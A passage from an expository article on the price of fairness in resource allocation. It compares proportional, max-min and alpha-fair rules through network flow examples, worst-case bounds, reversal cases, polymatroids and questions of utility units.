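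With ten links, switching from proportional to max-min fairness raises the long flow's rate by 0.41 and lowers each of the ten short flows' rates by the same amount, so the total falls by 3.68. Switching back would cut the long flow's rate by 82% and raise each short flow's rate by 82%, so the max-min allocation fails the percentage test for fairness by a wide margin.

In *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, Mo and Walrand (2000) discuss a similar network with two bottlenecks. They grant that one can argue for the max-min rates, but point out that the long flow then uses more resources than the others. On a line of ten links, max-min fairness gives every flow a rate of 1/2, so the long flow takes up 5 units of capacity and each short flow takes up 1/2. Under proportional fairness, each flow, long or short, takes up 10/11 of a unit.

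This conflict does not arise on a single link. All flows there use the same amount of capacity per unit of rate, so taking one unit of rate from one flow frees one unit for another. Mo and Walrand show that maximising the sum of any increasing, strictly concave function of the rates then gives every flow an equal share. Max-min and proportional fairness both choose that split, and neither reduces total throughput.

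These calculations assume a fixed set of flows that always have data to send. Massoulié and Roberts also studied random traffic, in which users request documents at random times and each flow ends when its document has arrived. For random traffic on the line network, they reached the opposite conclusion and preferred max-min fairness.

If no link is overloaded, the network eventually carries all the requested data under either rule, so the rules differ in how long each transfer takes. Suppose that long transfers use 30% of the capacity of every link, and that short transfers on each link use another 30%. With ten links, Massoulié and Roberts's formulas for proportional fairness imply an average speed of about 0.08 for long transfers and 0.4 for short ones. As the number of links L grows, the speed of long transfers falls roughly as 1/L under proportional fairness, but more slowly than 1/log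 L under max-min fairness. Slow transfers also stay in the network longer, an effect that the total at a single moment does not include. The price of fairness is therefore a poor guide to a network in which the set of active transfers depends on how quickly each one is served.

### The alpha-fair family

Proportional and max-min fairness both belong to a family of rules with one parameter, α, which sets the minimum rate of exchange. The planner maximises

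u₁^(1−α)/(1 − α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)/(1 − α)

for some α of zero or more. At α = 1 this expression is undefined, and the sum of logarithms takes its place. Setting α to 0 gives the utilitarian rule and setting it to 1 gives proportional fairness. As α goes to infinity, the allocation approaches max-min fairness.

Bertsimas and colleagues trace the family to the economist Tony Atkinson, who used the same function in 1970 to measure income inequality. Creedy (2021) explains in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality* that Atkinson wanted the value judgement behind an inequality measure to be explicit. The function represents the views of a hypothetical judge, and the parameter represents that judge's aversion to inequality.

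To help readers choose a value, Atkinson asked how much of a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one the judge would allow to leak away. The judge is indifferent when the share that arrives equals

(poorer person's income / richer person's income)^α.

If one person is twice as rich as the other and α is 1, the judge accepts a transfer as long as at least 50 cents of each dollar arrives. Creedy also gives the figure for α = 0.2, at which the judge tolerates a leak of only 13 cents. The tolerated leak rises to 75 cents at α = 2 and 97 cents at α = 5. As α increases further, the share that must arrive approaches zero, provided that the recipient is the poorer of the two.

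The economist Arthur Okun posed the same question using a tax, in a passage reproduced in The Incidental Economist's *Okun's leaky-bucket experiment*. Affluent families pay an average of $4,000, about 9% of their income, towards grants for four times as many low-income families. If no money leaked out in the transfer, each low-income family would receive $1,000. Okun asks how much could leak out before the reader would oppose the plan.

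If the low-income families have $5,000 each and we apply the rules directly to incomes, the utilitarian rule allows no leak. Proportional fairness allows a leak of about 88%, and the rule with α = 2 allows about 98.6%. Max-min fairness allows any leak, as long as some money arrives. Proportional fairness is therefore strict only compared with max-min, because it also allows very wasteful transfers when the gap between rich and poor is wide.

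Mo and Walrand brought the family into network engineering. They wanted to know whether computers could reach a fair division of capacity by adjusting how much data they have in transit, using only what they can observe themselves, and they designed protocols that do so for any α. In their definition, with equal weights for all players, an allocation v is α-fair if every other feasible allocation u satisfies

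(u₁ − v₁)/v₁^α + … + (uₙ − vₙ)/vₙ^α ≤ 0.

At α = 1 this is the percentage test, and at α = 0 it says that no other allocation has a larger total.

They also proved that the α-fair allocation approaches the max-min one as α grows. At any other allocation, the planner could raise one player's utility at the expense only of players who have more. For a large enough α, the poorer player's gain outweighs all of those losses together, because a unit of utility for a player with utility u has weight u^(−α), and the ratio between the poorer player's weight and a richer player's grows without limit. The α-fair allocations therefore cannot approach any other allocation, because the planner could improve on them.

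On the line with one long flow, the optimum has a simple formula. A small increase in x adds x^(−α) to the planner's objective for the long flow and takes away (1 − x)^(−α) for each of the L short flows. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

x^(−α) = L(1 − x)^(−α), so (1 − x)/x = L^(1/α) and x = 1/(1 + L^(1/α)).

The long flow's rate is therefore 1/(1 + L) at α = 1 and 1/(1 + √L) at α = 2, and it approaches 1/2 as α goes to infinity. The α = 2 rule minimises the sum of 1/rate over the flows, where 1/rate is the time a flow takes to send one unit of data. Virtamo calls this minimising potential delay in the lecture notes *Fairness*.

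For ten links the formula gives the following.

| α | Long flow | Each short flow | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 9.91 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 9.18 | 8.2% |
| 2 | 0.240 | 0.760 | 7.84 | 21.6% |
| 5 | 0.387 | 0.613 | 6.52 | 34.8% |
| ∞ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 45.0% |

The total falls steadily as α rises here, though it does not do so on every network.

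For any finite α, the price of fairness on this network tends to zero as the line gets longer, because L^(1/α) grows without limit. The decline can be slow. At α = 5, the line needs about 59,000 links before the price falls to 10%. The price stays near one half on arbitrarily long lines only in the max-min limit, but on a network of ordinary size, a high α gives nearly the same price.

### The largest possible loss at each alpha

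In their 2012 paper, Bertsimas and colleagues extended the two ceilings of 2011 to the whole family, under the same assumptions. For n players and any α above zero, the price of fairness is at most

1 − min [x^(1+1/α) + n − x] / [x^(1+1/α) + (n − x)x],

where the minimum is over all x from 1 to n.

The fraction is the share of the utilitarian total that remains on a line network with x links, x short flows and n − x long ones. Raising one long flow's rate lowers the rates of x short flows, so by the same calculation as above, each short flow gets x^(1/α) times a long flow's rate. Each link carries one short flow and all the long ones, so each long flow's rate is 1/(x^(1/α) + n − x). Adding up the rates of all n flows and dividing by the utilitarian total, x, gives the fraction in the theorem. By the theorem, no problem in the class loses a larger share of the total than the worst line network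 would if its number of links could be any real number from 1 to n.

Both of the 2011 ceilings follow from this formula. At α = 1, the numerator is x² + n − x and the denominator simplifies to nx, so the share kept is

x/n + 1/x − 1/n.

This is the expression from the proof for proportional fairness, with x in place of s, and its minimum at x = √n gives the 2011 ceiling. As α goes to infinity, the exponent 1 + 1/α goes to 1 and the share kept becomes

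n/[x(n + 1 − x)],

which is the max-min guarantee for a utilitarian total of x. Its minimum, at x = (n + 1)/2, gives the other ceiling.

For large n, Bertsimas and colleagues summarise the bound as 1 − Θ(n^(−α/(α+1))), where Θ means "of the order of", ignoring constant factors. The exponent comes from the case where x is large but still small compared with n. The share kept is then roughly x^(1/α)/n + 1/x. The first term rises with x and the second falls, and they are equal when x = n^(α/(α+1)). The guaranteed share therefore shrinks as n^(−1/2) under proportional fairness (α = 1), as n^(−2/3) at α = 2, and as 1/n in the max-min limit.

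The value of x at the minimum is the number of players the utilitarian planner serves in the worst case. As α rises, that number grows from a small fraction of the players to about half.

The bound is not always exact, because a real network must have a whole number of links. Bertsimas and colleagues constructed problems to see how close the loss could get to the bound. In these problems, two types of players share one resource and differ only in how much of it they need per unit of utility. Across the values of α and n they plotted, with up to 20 players, the loss came within half a percentage point of the bound on average and within 2.3 points at worst.

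### What the extra loss buys

Max-min fairness gives up more of the total to raise the lowest utility. To measure what other rules leave undone, Bertsimas and colleagues define the price of efficiency, the share by which the lowest utility under an α-fair rule falls short of the highest level it could have:

price of efficiency = 1 − (lowest utility under the α-fair rule) / (lowest utility under max-min fairness).

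In the running example, the lowest utility is 1/2 under proportional fairness and 4/7 under max-min fairness. The lowest utility is therefore 12.5% smaller under proportional fairness, and this percentage is its price of efficiency. On the line with ten links, the price of efficiency is 82%, because the long flow gets 1/11 under proportional fairness and 1/2 under max-min fairness.

They chose the lowest utility as the measure partly because more familiar measures of inequality do not always favour the max-min allocation. In their example, three players can receive either (0.5, 0.5, 0.8) or (0.45, 0.55, 0.72). Max-min fairness selects the first allocation, which has the higher minimum and also the larger total. But the second is more equal according to the Gini coefficient, the standard deviation and several other measures, because the best-off player is less far ahead.

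Under the same assumptions as before, the price of efficiency is at most

1 − min [(n − 1)x + x^(1−α)] / [n − 1 + x^(1−α)],

where x runs from λ to 1 and λ is the number between 0 and 1 that solves n − 1 + λ^(−α)(λ − 1) = 0. For large n the bound is 1 − Θ(n^(−1/α)). Unlike the bound on the lost total, it is tight for every n and α.

In the worst case, one player needs more of the resource per unit of utility than everyone else. Here x is that player's utility under the α-fair rule divided by the utility each other player gets. The lower limit λ keeps the problem within the class, because below it that player could no longer reach the same maximum utility as the others.

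At α = 1, λ is 1/n and the bound simplifies to (1 − 1/n)². Suppose four players, whose utilities cannot exceed 1, share one unit of a resource. Three of them need a quarter of a unit of the resource for each unit of utility, and the fourth needs a whole unit. Proportional fairness gives each player a quarter of the resource, so the utilities are (1, 1, 1, 1/4). Max-min fairness gives every player a utility of 4/7. The fourth player gets 56% less utility under proportional fairness than under max-min fairness, the most the theorem allows.

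On this problem, proportional fairness loses none of the total utility, because its allocation, (1, 1, 1, 1/4), is also the utilitarian one. Max-min fairness loses 30% of the total. It raises the fourth player's utility by 0.32 and lowers the other three players' utilities by a combined 1.29, so they lose about four units for each unit the fourth player gains. Proportional fairness doesn't lead to this trade because the fourth player already has a quarter of what each of the others has, and at that ratio a four-for-one exchange only breaks even.

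Evaluating both formulas for 4 and for 100 players gives these ceilings:

| α | Lost total, 4 players | Lost minimum, 4 players | Lost total, 100 players | Lost minimum, 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.3% | 82.5% | 64.3% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 25.0% | 56.3% | 81.0% | 98.0% |
| 2 | 29.9% | 32.0% | 90.0% | 81.8% |
| 5 | 33.4% | 12.6% | 94.2% | 44.1% |
| ∞ | 36.0% | 0 | 96.1% | 0 |

Proportional fairness does much worse on the minimum than on the total. With 100 players, it guarantees 19% of the largest total but only 2% of the highest possible minimum, so it can leave the worst-off player 98% below what was possible. Anyone who objects to max-min fairness because it can lose 96% of the total should also consider this loss.

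Bertsimas and colleagues suggest that managers use such ceilings to choose α. With four players, the two ceilings are nearly equal at α = 2, so they recommend that value to a manager who wants to balance the two losses. They add that a manager who would go above 2 might as well adopt max-min fairness, since the ceiling on the lost total rises only from about 30% to 36%. For a manager who will tolerate a 20% loss of the total, the paper gives α as about 1 in one place and about 0.5 in another, but the formula gives about 0.6. For very large groups, the two guaranteed shares shrink at the same rate when α is about 1.62, the solution of α/(α + 1) = 1/α.

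The weakness of this method is that the two ceilings in a row of the table generally belong to different problems, so a manager who chose α from the table would be guarding against two worst cases that may never occur together. For four players at α = 1, the 25% loss of the total occurs on a line of two links with two long flows. The long flows get 1/4 under proportional fairness and 1/3 under max-min fairness, so the lowest utility falls short by 25%, less than half of its ceiling. The 56.3% shortfall occurs on the problem with one costly player, where proportional fairness loses none of the total.

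## Single problems in which the order holds, vanishes or reverses

The ceilings give the worst-case loss under each rule, usually on different problems, but a planner with one problem needs to know which rule loses more efficiency on that problem. With two players, max-min fairness always loses at least as much as proportional fairness. With three or more, it can lose less, but only if the gains and losses fall in a particular pattern. On some problems the two rules lose the same amount, or nothing.

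Max-min here means raw max-min. Normalised max-min can have a larger total than proportional fairness even with two players, because dividing each player's outcome by their best possible outcome can change which player is worst off.

### Two players

Let v be the proportionally fair allocation, and let player 1 be the one with the lower utility there (either player, if they are tied). For any other feasible allocation u, the percentage changes sum to zero or less. Multiplying that inequality by v₂ gives

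(v₂/v₁)(u₁ − v₁) + (u₂ − v₂) ≤ 0.

The ratio v₂/v₁ is at least 1. If u gives player 1 at least as much as v does, the first term is therefore at least u₁ − v₁, and so

(u₁ − v₁) + (u₂ − v₂) ≤ 0.

In other words, no move away from v that helps the poorer player can raise the total.

The move to the max-min allocation is of this kind, because the lowest utility under max-min fairness is at least as high as the lowest at v, which is v₁, so player 1 gets at least v₁. The max-min total therefore cannot exceed the proportional total.

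The utilitarian allocation lies in the opposite direction, because it must give player 1 less than v₁ if its total is larger than the total at v. The proportional point is therefore between the utilitarian and max-min points on the frontier, the part of the boundary where neither player can gain without the other losing. In the running example, player 2 is the poorer player and gains at each step from the utilitarian point to the proportional point to the max-min point, while the total falls.

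Rachmilevitch traces this result to the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who showed in 1969 that some rescaling of the players' utilities makes Nash's solution both utilitarian and equal. This rescaling divides each player's utility by what that player gets at v. Both players then have 1 at v, and by the percentage test no feasible allocation has a larger rescaled total.

How close the proportional point, or Nash solution, is to the utilitarian or egalitarian point depends on the problem. Rachmilevitch (2015), in *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian*, argued that it leans towards the utilitarian side. In a later paper, Rachmilevitch qualifies this, using a midpoint that gives the two objectives equal weight. Suppose two players divide a pie, and a share x is worth x^a to one and x^b to the other, where a and b are different and both between 0 and 1. By this measure, Rachmilevitch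 finds that the Nash solution is closer to the utilitarian point if a + b is below 1 and closer to the egalitarian point if a + b is above 1.

With two players, the order of the two totals doesn't depend on convexity if proportional fairness means maximising the product of utilities. If the utilities sum to S and the lower one is a, their product is a(S − a), which grows with S and also grows with a until the two utilities are equal. The max-min allocation has at least as high a minimum as the proportionally fair allocation v. If it also had a larger total, it would have a larger product, which is impossible because v maximises the product. This argument fails with three players because the minimum and the total no longer determine the product.

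### What a reversal requires

With three players, the proportional point may not lie between the utilitarian and max-min points. In an example based on one by Rachmilevitch, three players share one unit of a resource. The whole unit would be worth 6 to player 1, 3 to player 2 and 1 to player 3. The utilitarian planner gives everything to player 1, for utilities of (6, 0, 0). Proportional fairness gives each player a third of the resource, for utilities of (2, 1, 1/3), and max-min fairness gives each player a utility of 2/3. Player 2 does better under proportional fairness than under either other rule.

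Proportional fairness still has the larger total here, 3.33 against 2. *On the Fairness of Rate Allocation in Gaussian Multiple Access Channel* (Shum and Sung, 2006) proves that, for any number of players, an allocation that gives everyone the same utility never has a larger total than the proportionally fair one. If everyone gets h, the product of the n utilities is hⁿ. The product of the utilities under proportional fairness is at least as large, so the geometric mean of those utilities is at least h. The average is never below the geometric mean, so their total is at least nh.

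This result covers the line networks and shared budgets of the previous sections, where max-min fairness equalised all the utilities, so those examples could not have produced a reversal. It also covers a radio station that sends separate data to several receivers. Shum and Sung show that max-min fairness gives all the receivers the same rate in the standard model of this channel, so proportional fairness has at least as large a total rate.

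The percentage test gives a broader condition under which moving from the proportional allocation to the max-min one cannot raise the total. The condition is that, for some level c, every player who gains from the move starts with at most c and every player who loses starts with at least c. Each unit gained then adds at least 1/c to the sum of percentage changes, and each unit lost subtracts at most 1/c. That sum cannot be positive, so the units gained cannot outnumber the units lost.

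A reversal can occur only if someone who gains from the move from proportional to max-min fairness started with more than someone who loses. This cannot happen with two players, because the poorer one never loses. With three or more, it can happen if the planner cannot help the worst-off player without also helping a rich one.

### Problems where neither rule costs anything

If proportional fairness gives everyone the same utility, the percentage test reduces to a comparison of totals. That allocation is then also the utilitarian and the max-min allocation, so neither form of fairness reduces total utility.

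There is also a whole class of problems in which both prices are zero, even though the players may end up with very different utilities. In these problems the utility set is a polymatroid. Every group S of players has a limit f(S) on the sum of its members' utilities, and an allocation is feasible if no utility is negative and every group respects its limit. The limits must satisfy three conditions:

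- The limit for the empty group is zero.
- Adding players to a group never lowers its limit.
- For any two groups S and T, f(S) + f(T) ≥ f(S ∪ T) + f(S ∩ T).

The last condition, called submodularity, means that a player adds less to the limit of a large group than to the limit of a smaller group inside it.

In *Fairness in Multiuser Systems with Polymatroid Capacity Region*, Maddah-Ali, Mobasher and Khandani apply this structure to radio systems in which several transmitters send to one receiver. In the simplest model, a group of transmitters can together send at most ½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits per use of the channel, where P is the group's combined power and N is the noise power. If N is 1 and two transmitters have powers of 3 and 60, the limits are 1 bit for the weak transmitter alone, about 2.97 for the strong one alone and 3 for both together.

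The Pareto-optimal allocations range from about (0.03, 2.97) to (1, 2), and all of them total 3. Both fair rules give (1, 2). The weak transmitter gets as much as it can physically send, without reducing the total.

Every Pareto-optimal allocation of a polymatroid has the same total utility. A group is full if its members' utilities add up to its limit. At a Pareto-optimal allocation, every player belongs to a full group, since otherwise the planner could raise that player's utility without lowering anyone else's. If two groups S and T are full, their totals add up to f(S) + f(T), which is at least f(S ∪ T) + f(S ∩ T). This sum also equals the total for S ∪ T plus the total for S ∩ T, and neither total can exceed its limit. Both must therefore equal their limits, so the union is full. Merging full groups in this way eventually includes every player, so the total utility is f of the set of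 all players.

Shum and Sung proved that max-min and proportional fairness choose the same point on a polymatroid. Among the allocations with the full total, the max-min one has the highest minimum utility, the largest sum of the two lowest utilities, and so on for any number of players. It therefore also has the largest sum of logarithms, or of any other concave function applied to each utility, so every α-fair rule with α above zero chooses it too. Where a transfer between two players is possible, one player's gain equals the other's loss, so proportional fairness also favours every possible transfer from a richer player to a poorer one.

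### Several scarce resources

When each user needs several resources together, the trade-off between fairness and efficiency depends on which resources run short. In *Multi-Resource Allocation*, Joe-Wong, Sen and colleagues (2012) studied data centres whose users need processors and memory in fixed proportions. They measured efficiency by the total number of jobs and looked for conditions under which equal treatment does not reduce it.

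In one of their examples, each of user 1's jobs needs 1 processor and 4 GB of memory, and each of user 2's needs 3 processors and 1 GB. Jobs are divisible, and the centre has 9 processors. If it also has 11.25 GB of memory, giving each user 2.25 jobs uses up both resources. The utilitarian, proportional and max-min rules all choose this allocation, which totals 4.5 jobs.

With 18 GB, the utilitarian planner gives user 1 about 4.09 jobs and user 2 about 1.64, for a total of 5.73. Proportional fairness gives the same allocation. User 2 could gain a third of a job for each job user 1 gave up, but user 2 already has 40% as many jobs as user 1, so user 2's percentage gain would be smaller than user 1's percentage loss. Max-min fairness still gives each user 2.25 jobs, which leaves the extra memory unused and the total 21.4% below the maximum. In this example, α-fairness applied to numbers of jobs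 reduces the total only when α exceeds about 1.2.

Joe-Wong and colleagues give a condition for the case where as many resources run out as there are users. Equal numbers of jobs give the largest total if a set of one job from every user would use the same fraction of each resource's supply. In the example, such a set takes 4 of the 9 processors and 5 of the 11.25 GB, both of which are four ninths.

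If only one allocation has the largest total, and it uses up fewer resources than there are users, then it gives some user no jobs. Max-min and proportional fairness both give every user something when that is possible, so both then fall short of the largest total. A user who needs more of every resource than another user gets nothing in any allocation with the largest total. With a single resource, giving all users the same number of jobs maximises the total only if they all need the same amount per job.

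The two rules can also lose the same positive amount. Wang (2005), in *A Theoretical Study of Internet Congestion Control*, describes a network in which four large links each carry a one-link flow. Two long flows share a small fifth link, and each also crosses two of the large ones. If the large links have a capacity of 10 and the small one a capacity of 2, then by symmetry both fair rules give each long flow a rate of 1, which leaves 9 for each one-link flow. The total is 38, compared with a utilitarian total of 40, so each rule loses 5%.

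Wang used this network to show that extra capacity can lower the total. If the small link's capacity rises to 3, each long flow gets 1.5 and each one-link flow falls to 8.5. The total falls to 37 and the price of fairness rises to 7.5% under both rules, because each unit of rate that a long flow gains takes one unit from each of two other flows.

### Networks in which a fairer rule carries more

A larger α does not always mean a lower total in networks, although earlier examples had suggested that it does. Tang, Wang and Low (2006) found the first counterexample, in *Counter-intuitive throughput behaviors in networks under end-to-end control*. Their work on the question began with a 2004 conference paper, *Is fair allocation always inefficient*, which Bertsimas and colleagues cite in *The Price of Fairness*.

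Their method was to calculate how the rates change when α rises slightly. As long as the same links stay full, the changes in the rates must cancel out on each of those links. Every possible change is then a combination of M basic swaps, where M is the number of flows minus the number of full links (assuming that no full link's constraint follows from the others). If zᵢ lists the rate changes in swap i, three quantities determine what happens to the total:

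- βᵢ is the amount by which one unit of swap i lowers the total.
- μᵢ is the strength with which a higher α favours swap i. It equals −Σ zᵢₖ xₖ^(−α) log xₖ, summed over the flows k, where xₖ is the rate of flow k.
- A is a matrix that describes how the swaps interact. Its entry in row i and column j is α Σ zᵢₖ zⱼₖ xₖ^(−α−1).

The total changes at the rate −βᵀA⁻¹μ, where β and μ are the lists of the βᵢ and μᵢ. If Āᵢ is the matrix A with row i replaced by β, then the total does not rise with α exactly when

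μ₁ det Ā₁ + … + μ_M det Ā_M ≥ 0.

Wang concedes that this condition is hard to interpret. It becomes much simpler if every link is full and carries a one-link flow of its own. Each swap then raises one long flow by a unit and lowers the one-link flow on each of its links by a unit, so

total = sum of capacities − Σ (links crossed − 1) × rate,

where the sum runs over the long flows.

On a network like this with only one long flow, the belief is correct. A higher α never lowers the long flow's rate, so it never raises the total. For example, with two links of capacities 1 and 2, the total is 2.58 under proportional fairness and 2.5 under max-min fairness. Wang proves that the belief also holds with two long flows that cross the same number of links. Both results hold for any link capacities, although unequal capacities had made earlier examples hard to solve.

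The counterexample is a line of five links, each with its own one-link flow, plus two long flows that cross different numbers of links. Links 1 and 2 have a capacity of 10, and links 3, 4 and 5 have a capacity of 1,000. Flow 6 crosses links 2 to 5, and flow 7 crosses links 1 and 2. Solving for the rates gives the following.

| Flow | Links | α = 1 (proportional) | α = 2 | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
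| 1 | 1 | 7.49 | 6.91 | 6.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.77 | 3.45 | 3.33 |
| 3, 4 and 5, each | 3, 4 and 5 | 996.27 | 996.55 | 996.67 |
| 6 | 2 to 5 | 3.73 | 3.45 | 3.33 |
| 7 | 1 and 2 | 2.51 | 3.09 | 3.33 |
| Total | | 3,006.32 | 3,006.55 | 3,006.67 |

Flow 7 has the lowest rate under proportional fairness, even though flow 6 crosses twice as many links. Wang explains this with congestion prices. A link's congestion price is how much the planner's objective would rise if the link had one more unit of capacity. At α = 1, the price is about 0.13 on link 1 and 0.27 on link 2, but only 0.001 on each of the large links. The prices along flow 7's route add up to 0.40, compared with 0.27 for flow 6. A higher α favours the flows whose routes have the highest total congestion price, and these are not always the longest routes.

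Moving from proportional to max-min fairness raises flow 7's rate by 0.83 and lowers flow 6's by 0.39. Each unit that flow 7 gains lowers the total rate by one, and each unit that flow 6 gives up raises it by three, so the total rises by 0.35. This fits the pattern that a reversal requires, because the slowest flow gains and the capacity that flow 6 gives up on the large links goes to the three fastest flows.

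The gain is tiny, since proportional fairness loses 0.453% of the utilitarian total of 3,020 and max-min fairness loses 0.442%. It depends on the large links having plenty of spare capacity. If their capacity is 100 instead of 1,000, proportional fairness has the larger total again, 306.93 against 306.67. Wang gives half the capacity of a small link as a rough upper limit on the gain, and leaves open whether reversals on other networks can be much larger.

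Even here, adding some fairness first reduces the total, which falls from 3,020 at α = 0 to a minimum near α = 0.95 and then rises. Tang and colleagues proved that the turning point can be arbitrarily close to zero on a suitable network, but the total is always largest at α = 0.

Having many more flows than full links can reverse the order, but does not guarantee it. Because real networks have this feature, Wang suggests that the belief could be wrong more often than right in practice, but concludes that the likely frequency is unclear. Joe-Wong and colleagues extended the analysis to data centres, where jobs use resources in different amounts, and report a numerical example in which a greater emphasis on fairness raises the number of jobs.

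### A larger reversal with three players

Outside networks of this kind, it is easy to construct a larger reversal. Suppose that a planner chooses the size t of a project, anywhere from −1 to 2/3, and that three players get the utilities

(1 + t, 20 + 10t, 2 − 3t).

The planner can also give any player less. A larger project benefits player 2 ten times as much as player 1, and player 3 pays for it. The total is 23 + 8t.

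| Rule | t | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 2/3 | 1.67 | 26.67 | 0 | 28.33 | 0 |
| Proportional fairness | 0 | 1 | 20 | 2 | 23 | 18.8% |
| Max-min fairness | 1/4 | 1.25 | 22.5 | 1.25 | 25 | 11.8% |

Starting from t = 0, enlarging the project by a small amount t changes the three utilities by 100t%, 50t% and −150t%. These changes sum to zero, so the allocation at t = 0 passes the percentage test. Under max-min fairness, the planner enlarges the project until player 1's utility equals player 3's, at t = 1/4.

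For each unit that player 1 gains, player 3 loses three, so the total would fall if they were the only players. But player 2 also gains ten units. Proportional fairness gives those ten units little weight because player 2 already has 20. Max-min fairness gives them no weight, but it still produces the larger total because the planner cannot help player 1, the worst-off, without also helping player 2.

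The players' best outcomes in this problem are very unequal, at 1.67, 26.67 and 5. Normalised max-min chooses t = −1/6 instead, which gives a total of 21.67, below the proportional total. A larger example shows that a reversal can occur even when the best outcomes are equal.

### A reversal with equal best outcomes

Take thirty players in three groups of ten, A, B and C. Two of the feasible allocations are M and P:

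| Allocation | Each player in A | Each player in B | Each player in C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 12 |
| P | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 10.9 |

The planner can also give any single player a utility of 1 and everyone else nothing. The utility set contains every lottery over these 32 options and every allocation that gives no player more than such a lottery does. The set is convex and compact, and every player's maximum utility is 1, so the problem meets the conditions of the worst-case theorem. M is the utilitarian allocation because no option has a larger total utility.

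Max-min fairness also chooses M. This can be shown with a weighted average of the players' utilities, in which each player in A has a weight of 1/11, each player in B has a weight of 0 and each player in C has a weight of 1/110. The thirty weights sum to 1, so the lowest utility in any allocation is at most this average. The average is exactly 0.1 at both M and P, and at most 1/11 (about 0.091) when a single player gets everything. So no lottery can raise the lowest utility above 0.1, the level that M reaches.

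A lottery that keeps the minimum at 0.1 must choose M with certainty. Every option except M and P has a weighted average below 0.1, and any chance of P would lower the utilities in group A below 0.1. Max-min fairness therefore loses no efficiency.

Proportional fairness chooses P. Moving from P to M raises each A player's payoff by 11.1% and each B player's by 25%, but lowers each C player's by 50%. These changes sum to about −139% over all thirty players, so M fails the percentage test. Giving everything to one player also fails, because even a player in A would gain only about 1,011%, while each of the other 29 would lose 100%. No lottery over these options and P can pass either, because its sum of percentage changes is the average of the sums for its outcomes.

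Proportional fairness therefore loses 1.1 of the available 12, or 9.2%. This is consistent with the worst-case theorem, which bounds the loss at about two thirds of the total for thirty players.

The pattern of gains is the same as in the three-player problem. M raises the poorest group slightly, from 0.09 to 0.1, and the richest group from 0.8 to 1. The middle group loses, but only half as much as the richest group gains.

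Each group needs at least ten members for these numbers to work. A planner can always hold a lottery that gives each player some chance of getting everything, and this lottery is more valuable to each player when there are fewer players. With nine players in each group, mixing P with a small chance of full utility for each player in A would raise everyone above 0.1, and max-min fairness would no longer choose M.

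## Unequal best outcomes and the choice of units

With two players, max-min fairness can produce a larger total than proportional fairness only if it is normalised and the players' best outcomes differ. Best outcomes usually differ when a planner counts life-years, minutes of delay or dollars. For example, one patient could gain twenty years from a transplant and another only two. Unequal best outcomes increase the maximum efficiency loss under proportional fairness and normalised max-min fairness, and they remove any limit on the loss under raw max-min fairness.

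### The same decision in different units

Suppose that both players in the running example receive money, and that we start counting player 1's money in quarters while still counting player 2's in dollars. Player 1's utilities are then four times as large, and the utility set becomes

(3/16)u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1, with u₁ between 0 and 4 and u₂ between 0 and 1.

Proportional fairness still gives each player half of the resource, with utilities (8/3, 1/2). The product of the utilities is four times as large as before at every allocation, so the same allocation maximises it. Normalised max-min gives utilities (16/7, 4/7). Each player still gets four sevenths of their best outcome, because player 1's best outcome has quadrupled along with their utility.

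Raw max-min gives both players 16/19, or about 0.84. In the old units, player 1 drops from 0.57 to 0.21. Measuring in quarters makes player 1's number four times as large, so the rule moves most of the resource to player 2.

A rule is scale-invariant if multiplying one player's utility by a positive constant does not change the decision it chooses. Proportional fairness and normalised max-min have this property, but raw max-min does not. Rachmilevitch credits the two-player form of raw max-min to Kalai (1977) and notes that it is not scale-invariant.

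Proportional fairness is also the only scale-invariant rule in the alpha-fair family. When α ≠ 1, multiplying a player's utility by s multiplies that player's term in the planner's objective by s^(1−α), which changes the player's weight relative to everyone else. When α = 1, it only adds the constant log s, which doesn't change the optimal allocation.

The total is not scale-invariant, so the price of fairness depends on the units even when the decision does not. The table gives the prices in the running example after we multiply player 1's utility by various factors.

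| Factor for player 1 | Proportional | Normalised max-min | Raw max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 16.7% | 14.3% | 20.0% |
| 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 4 | 25.5% | 32.8% | 60.4% |

At a factor of 3/4, a unit of utility takes the same amount of the resource for either player, so every division that uses up the resource gives the same total utility. At a factor of 1/2, a unit of utility takes more of the resource for player 1 than for player 2, so the utilitarian planner serves player 2 first. Normalised max-min then loses less total utility than proportional fairness.

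Proportional fairness loses no efficiency in any problem if utilities are measured in the units of Shapley's rescaling. A price of fairness is therefore informative only if the planner has a reason for choosing the units used to calculate it.

Both scale-invariant rules still depend on where zero is. Suppose player 1 in the original example has one extra unit of utility that no decision can affect, and the planner counts it. The product to maximise is now (1 + u₁)u₂, where u₁ still excludes the extra unit. In terms of (u₁, u₂), proportional fairness moves from (2/3, 1/2) to (1/6, 7/8), and normalised max-min moves from (4/7, 4/7) to (2/5, 7/10). In Nash's bargaining problem, the fallback outcome fixes the zero. A planner who allocates organs must decide whether to count only the years a transplant adds or all the years a patient has left, and this decision may change which patients the two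 fair rules choose.

### When a planner may normalise

Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes two views of the numbers in a bargaining problem. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions rest on the view that the numbers only represent preferences, including preferences over lotteries, and that their size has no meaning. The utilitarian and egalitarian solutions rest on the view that the numbers have a concrete meaning, such as willingness to pay.

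Normalising is harmless on the first view, so the ceilings for equal best outcomes apply. But adding the normalised utilities assumes that everyone's best outcome is worth the same, so it is then unclear what the total measures. There is a separate dispute about whether anyone can compare utilities between people at all.

*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Yifeng Cao, Yichuan Ding and Daniel Granot) gives three cases in which outcomes share a unit. Transplant planners count quality-adjusted life-years, air traffic managers count minutes of delay, and firms count money. Dividing each person's outcome by the best that person could get would change what the total measures. If one patient could gain twenty years and another could gain two, the normalised total would count ten years for the first patient as equal to one year for the second, which makes it useless to a planner who wants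 the most life-years.

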